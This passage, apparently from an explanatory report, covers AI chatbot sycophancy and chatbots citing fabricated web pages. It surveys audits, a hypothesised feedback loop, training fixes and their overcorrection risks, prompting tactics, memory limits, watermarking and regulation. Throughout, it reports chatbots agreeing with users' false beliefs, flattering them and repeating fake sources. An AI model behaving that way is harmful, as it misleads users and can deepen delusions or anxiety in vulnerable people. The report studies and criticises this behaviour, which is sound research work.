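The audits establish that fabricated pages do reach users through chatbots, particularly on obscure or very recent topics. Some critics fear something worse, in which sycophancy and fabricated sources reinforce each other:

1. A user who half believes a falsehood asks a leading question.
2. The chatbot's search finds fabricated pages that support it.
3. The chatbot agrees and cites them.
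4. The user shares the answer, which becomes another page for later searches to find.

Researchers have seen chatbots retrieve fabricated evidence and agree with it. Copilot did so with AmigoNews.net, and Perplexity did so with the posts about Grosu. In one of Full Fact's tests, a Gemini model claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as support. The question was neutral, so a chatbot can repeat fabricated content even when the user has expressed no view for it to agree with.

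It is reasonable to infer that leading questions make this more likely. The chatbot builds its search query from the user's words, and a query that contains the details of a false story will match the pages those details came from. The questions that copied details from Pravda stories produced the most Pravda citations. Models are also more likely to endorse a false belief when the user has expressed it. But none of the audits separated the effect of the question's wording from the effect of the sources.

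An experiment could test whether leading questions and fabricated pages reinforce each other by asking neutral and leading versions of the same question, with and without a fabricated page in the search results. Suppose a chatbot endorsed the falsehood 5 percent of the time with neither, 15 percent with the leading question alone and 15 percent with the fabricated page alone. If the effects added up, the two together would produce 25 percent. A result of 60 percent would show that they reinforce each other, perhaps because the chatbot can cite the page to justify agreeing. The loop can also occur without fabricated pages, since a chatbot can please a user by selecting genuine pages that support the user's view.

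The evidence is thinnest on sharing. Bixonimania comes closest to a complete loop, because it went from fake studies into chatbots' answers and then into a peer-reviewed journal. The fact-checking site SEE Check states that the researchers who cited bixonimania had relied on AI-assisted searches, but Osmanović Thunström told the site only that they "probably" asked an AI system for rare conditions and didn't read the source. She also believes their article made language models treat the disease as more credible. This is plausible, but she gives no before-and-after figures. Perplexity and Copilot have cited social media posts, so shared material can return in answers, but the known examples are propagandists' posts, not copies of a chatbot's mistakes.

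None of these studies followed a falsehood through the whole loop, so the loop's strength is unknown. A simple calculation shows what researchers would need to measure. Suppose 1,000 false answers lead users to publish 20 posts, search engines pick up two of them, and each of those two leads to 50 more false answers. The second round then has 100 false answers, the third has ten, and the loop adds only about 11 percent to the original number. If each of the two posts led to 600 false answers, every round would be larger than the last until something stopped the spread. Growth is most likely in a data void, where one new post can change what a search finds.

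Corrections can reach chatbots' answers in the same ways. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich whom NPR interviewed, has found that chatbots give inaccurate answers more often when reliable sources are scarce, but that fact-checks in the training data can greatly improve their answers. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, described chatbots finding the only existing debunk of a conspiracy theory in a Turkish source and summarising it for him in English. An ordinary search in English would probably have missed it.

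## What reduces the harm

Sycophancy doesn't seem to be fading as models improve. Stanford researchers checked whether language models still had the weaknesses described in earlier papers. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after the first paper about them, and the newest models hardly ever invent references. But three weaknesses had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with users, according to Vladimir Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report. Any improvement will probably require deliberate effort, which can include changing the model or the conversation, preparing people for fakes, or passing laws.

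### Training a model to keep a correct answer

Developers can fine-tune a model on conversations in which the user is wrong and the assistant sticks to the right answer. Supplying the right answers is expensive for a large training set and impossible for unsettled questions. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need them.

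They borrowed the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Dražen Prelec published in 2004 for drawing honest answers from groups of people. The model writes a group of responses to one true-or-false question, and the prompt includes the user's opinion. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of how many responses in the group will answer "true". The answer then earns

ln(share of responses that gave it / share that the group predicted)

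plus a score for the accuracy of the prediction.

Suppose a user insists that a false statement is true. Four of the model's ten responses agree and six disagree, although the model predicted each time that six would agree. Disagreement is more common than predicted, so it scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about +0.41, while agreement scores about −0.41. Training then makes disagreement more likely. Roughly speaking, the method works because the model has the user's opinion as input for every response and can predict that other responses will agree with it, so agreement is seldom more common than predicted.

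After training, the model changed its answers under pressure 4 percent of the time, down from 23 percent, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent. Two older methods that use known answers did about as well with much less computing power, so the new method makes most sense where such answers are scarce. The new method rewards a model for reporting its own belief, whether or not that belief is true. If the model has learned a falsehood, this training may teach it to defend the falsehood.

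When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent on prompts written to provoke them. It also acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction. OpenAI chose the prompts and the scoring, and one of its later models still often gave in to the persistent user in *SPINE*, so a model that scores well on a company's test may still give in when a user persists.

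### Overcorrection

A model could avoid giving in to users by never changing its answers, but then it would also ignore people who had caught a real mistake. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four small open models for both problems. When a model's first answer was right, the researchers objected without evidence. When it was wrong, they supplied a reference note that supported the right answer. Before any extra training, the models gave up 17 to 74 percent of their correct answers on average, and used the notes to correct 54 to 64 percent of their wrong ones.

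The researchers then fine-tuned the models on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Some pairs trained a model to withstand pressure, and others trained it to accept evidence. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of fact-checking questions, as changes in percentage points.

| Training | Gave up correct answers | Accepted evidence from a note | Accepted the same evidence from the user |
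|---|---|---|---|
| Against pressure only | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| For evidence only | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| Both together | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

Training against pressure alone did more harm than good here. On a separate batch of these questions, the untrained model gave up about 91 percent of its correct answers under pressure and accepted about 80 percent of well-supported corrections. If those rates hold for the batch in the table, the model trained against pressure alone still gave in more than half the time and accepted only about a quarter of well-supported corrections. Training on both kinds of pair kept most of the gain in resistance to pressure without the drop in accepted corrections.

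This was the worst case, and on questions about obscure people and works, the same training made the same model both firmer and more open to evidence. But three of the models lost some openness to evidence on three of the four question sets. The fourth model, Qwen3 8B, had been the most resistant before training, and training against pressure increased its capitulation on every set. Changes in accuracy on plain questions ranged from a fall of 8.5 points to a rise of 7.8. Combined training helped, but each model still had at least one question set on which the two behaviours did not improve together, and Qwen3 had three.

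Ma and colleagues looked inside the models for an explanation and found that many of the same components drive both behaviours, so reducing one tends to reduce the other. Larger models may separate the two better, but a developer who measures only capitulation can't tell whether theirs does.

Overcorrection is harder to detect when a question has no agreed answer, because nobody can say which changes of position were improvements. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing a model's change of position with the change that rational updating would justify. A model that moved much further than the user's information warranted would count as sycophantic, even on a matter of taste. The same comparison could also identify a model that moved too little.

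Training a model against sycophancy may also make it less warm. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a benefit, but its procedure also shows this risk. To train some of the comparison models, the researchers had an AI system write 400 bad examples, with instructions to agree early and "use warm, praising, and supportive language". A model that learns to avoid such examples may learn to avoid warmth as well as false agreement. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) recommends that developers give less weight to user satisfaction only where it conflicts with a correction the user needs.

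### Incentives that training leaves in place

Developers could also stop rewarding agreement, but *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) argues mathematically that this would not remove the incentive for sycophancy. It considers a company that wants its model to look as reliable as advertised, and users who mostly check the answers that surprise them. Users check an answer less when it is close to what they already think, so leaning towards their view hides the model's errors.

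If users checked every answer equally, the company would gain by making answers bolder than the model's knowledge justified, because a very reliable source would give bold answers, so more checking would replace flattery with exaggeration. In this theory, sycophancy fades as the model's real precision approaches its advertised precision, so companies could reduce sycophancy by advertising more modestly. The argument assumes that something shapes the answers to protect the company's reputation, and a proof can't show how strongly that happens in practice.

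Other proposals concern the training data. Yang and colleagues found that much of the sycophancy in their three models was present before preference training, so they recommend that developers consider sycophancy when selecting data for pre-training and instruction tuning. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) proposes auditing the preference data and the scoring rules that automated judges follow. These proposals are sensible, but they come from studies of the causes of sycophancy, which don't establish how much of it such screening would remove.

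### Asking differently

Users can reduce sycophancy by asking a question instead of stating an opinion. *Ask don't tell* (Dubois et al., 2026) compared questions with statements, beliefs and convictions, and varied whether the prompt was in the first person. The models were substantially more sycophantic when the user didn't ask a question. Sycophancy also rose with each step in the user's certainty and with first-person wording. In the earlier example, "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney" would therefore be riskier than "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?"

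The researchers also had models turn the user's statement into a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy more than telling a model not to be sycophantic. The UK's AISI, where the study originated, calls this a simple strategy. A developer could build it into a chatbot so that users don't have to remember to rephrase their statements. It suits factual claims best. In a personal dispute, such as a man's quarrel with his brother, the user can't easily remove himself from the story, and a neutral question based on his account would still omit whatever he left out.

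Direct instructions are easier to use, but their wording matters because they can make a model overcorrect. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) used two for comparison. The gentle one asks the model to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing, and to point out problems softly. The assertive one tells it to treat claims as hypotheses and adds, "Do not change your answer merely because the user pushes back." The word "merely" still allows the model to change its answer when the user has evidence.

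A user can also ask for the case against their own view, which should help counter one-sided evidence. But in the number-rule experiment, random examples helped people more than counterexamples did. Someone worried about a vaccine might therefore do better to ask how common each outcome is than to ask for five reasons to relax.

### Limiting what a chatbot remembers

MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026) warns that long-term context can lead a model to mirror the user's viewpoint. In a two-week study of real conversations, the researchers tested the same models with and without the stored context, so switching memory off should undo the extra agreeableness they found.

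A chatbot without memory is less convenient because it can't recall that a user is allergic to penicillin or has already tried restarting the router. Developers could keep facts like these and discard the user's opinions, which would be one form of the "memory-aware safeguards" that *From Preference Data to Personalization* calls for. The two can't always be separated, because a person's job, religion or home town can reveal a good deal about their politics.

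### What users notice

Warnings and prompts help only if people know when they need them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) covers 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. Many people had noticed flattery, including one who complained that every technical answer opened with praise for the question.

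Some users tested the chatbot by proposing a business plan with a deliberate flaw to see whether it would object, by pretending to be somebody else, or by asking another chatbot the same question. Others noticed that the answer reversed when they changed the wording, which is close to how researchers detect sycophancy. Once users noticed the sycophancy, they gave the chatbot a more critical persona or reworded their prompts. An earlier user study that Noshin and colleagues cite found that people also asked for alternatives, changed the chatbot's standing instructions or relied on it less.

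People who post about sycophancy have already noticed it, so we can't tell from the forum how many users never notice it. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, participants were about as likely to call the sycophantic chatbot objective as the disapproving one. People may recognise gushing praise more easily than a slanted answer, which would explain both findings. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* similarly distinguishes a flattering manner from "opinion adaptation", in which a chatbot starts with one position and slowly moves towards the user's. For example, it might praise self-driving cars, then back away when the user expresses distrust.

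Noshin and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted a chatbot less when it was both sycophantic and very friendly, because its agreement seemed insincere. Removing only the compliments might therefore make people less suspicious of a misleading chatbot. The simulations of informed users showed that knowing about sycophancy doesn't fully protect users from it.

Some forum users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation welcomed affirmation as emotional support, and Noshin and colleagues argue against eliminating sycophancy entirely. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy is testing whether developers can tune sycophancy for different users. But the people who most want agreement may include those it harms most. One forum user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT provided illness statistics without question and made the anxiety worse. A better setting would adjust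 the chatbot's tone without changing the facts it gives.

### Corrections before exposure

In IPIE's meta-analysis, the most reliable remedy for fabricated articles and images is to give people corrective information before they see a falsehood. Valenzuela and Herasimenka describe this information as a brief explanation of how AI systems generate content, a reminder that the systems make errors, or a short prompt to think about accuracy. It lowered the credibility of falsehoods by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations.

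Suppose people's ratings of a false article form a bell curve, and 50 of 100 readers rate it as more likely true than false. Lowering the ratings by 0.43 standard deviations would reduce that number to about 33, and lowering them by 0.17 would reduce it to about 43. The larger effect would be worth having for a message that takes seconds to read, but most of those who believed the article would still believe it.

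The effect also depends on reaching people in time, which is hard in the first hours after an attack. General warnings can make people more doubtful of true stories too, as the warning videos did in Tulin and Pantazi's experiment. A message about a specific false claim should cause less of this doubt than a reminder that anything might be fake, but somebody has to anticipate the claim.

Labels on content are less dependable. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of the meta-analysis, they reduce credibility modestly on average, but the effect varies widely with the medium, design and context. Valenzuela and Herasimenka add that a badly made label can do nothing or backfire. One problem is that "made with AI" describes how someone produced an item, but readers may take it as a judgement of whether the item is true. The label would reduce the credibility of an accurate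 article that a journalist translated with AI, and it would not apply to the old photograph of Saddam Hussein that people passed off as Nicolás Maduro.

### Provenance metadata and watermarks

A platform can label AI content only if it can recognise it. One way to do this is through provenance metadata, a record attached to a file that shows which camera or program made it and how it was later edited. The best-known standard, C2PA, adds a cryptographic signature so that changes to the record or the picture can be detected. But a screenshot creates a new file without the record, and many platforms strip metadata when users upload an image.

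A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. An image generator can shift the values of many pixels by amounts too small to see, and a detector designed for that pattern can find it. Text generators can do something similar by slightly favouring certain words wherever several would fit. Watermarks often survive a screenshot or moderate compression. They are less likely to survive heavy editing, and rewriting a text with another model can remove its watermark.

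Both methods fail if the tool never adds a mark, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer can usually delete the step that adds it. Suppose 70 of 100 fake videos come from tools that attach metadata, and four-fifths of those lose it as people copy them. The metadata would help identify the 14 that still carry it, but a viewer who took missing metadata as a sign of authenticity would be wrong about the other 86.

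A positive result can also mislead. Google's detector could not tell whether AI had generated the satellite image of the naval base in Bahrain or edited it. A genuine photograph sharpened with an AI editor might carry the same mark, and a politician could cite the mark as proof of forgery. Signed records from cameras are more useful against the liar's dividend, because they let honest photographers show where a picture came from.

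### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these techniques mandatory. Its transparency rules, in Article 50, began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic content in a form that machines can detect. A deal between the Parliament and the Council in May 2026 gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Anyone who uses AI professionally must disclose when they have used it to make a deepfake or to write text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

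Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The fines should influence the large developers but are much less of a threat to anonymous propagandists outside Europe. The operator of an AI news site could also exploit the exception for reviewed text by claiming that an editor had looked at every article.

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to disclose that the companion is AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York requires a reminder of the disclosure at least every three hours during continuing use. California requires the same for users the operator knows are minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. In simulations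 by Chandra and colleagues, a naive user could become 99 percent sure of a falsehood after 12 validating replies, which a chatbot can easily give in less than three hours.

None of these disclosure duties covers sycophancy. A chatbot can say clearly that it is an AI and then tell a woman that her neighbours are spying on her. In March 2026, Cheng and colleagues, quoted in Neuroscience News, called sycophancy a "distinct and currently unregulated category of harm".

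Some other rules come closer to covering sycophancy. The AI Act bans purposefully manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An extreme case of sycophancy might qualify, but the ban would be hard to apply to a chatbot that learned to agree with users from its training examples. Washington State's House Bill 2225, passed in 2026, prohibits companion chatbots from using manipulative techniques on minors, including excessive praise meant to foster emotional attachment. That covers flattery, but not a neutrally worded answer that gives only the evidence a user wants to hear.

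Existing consumer law may go further. In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general warned AI companies that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" could already violate state laws. A court enforcing that view would have to decide how much agreement is too much, and current benchmarks would be of little help because they often give conflicting results about which chatbots are sycophantic.
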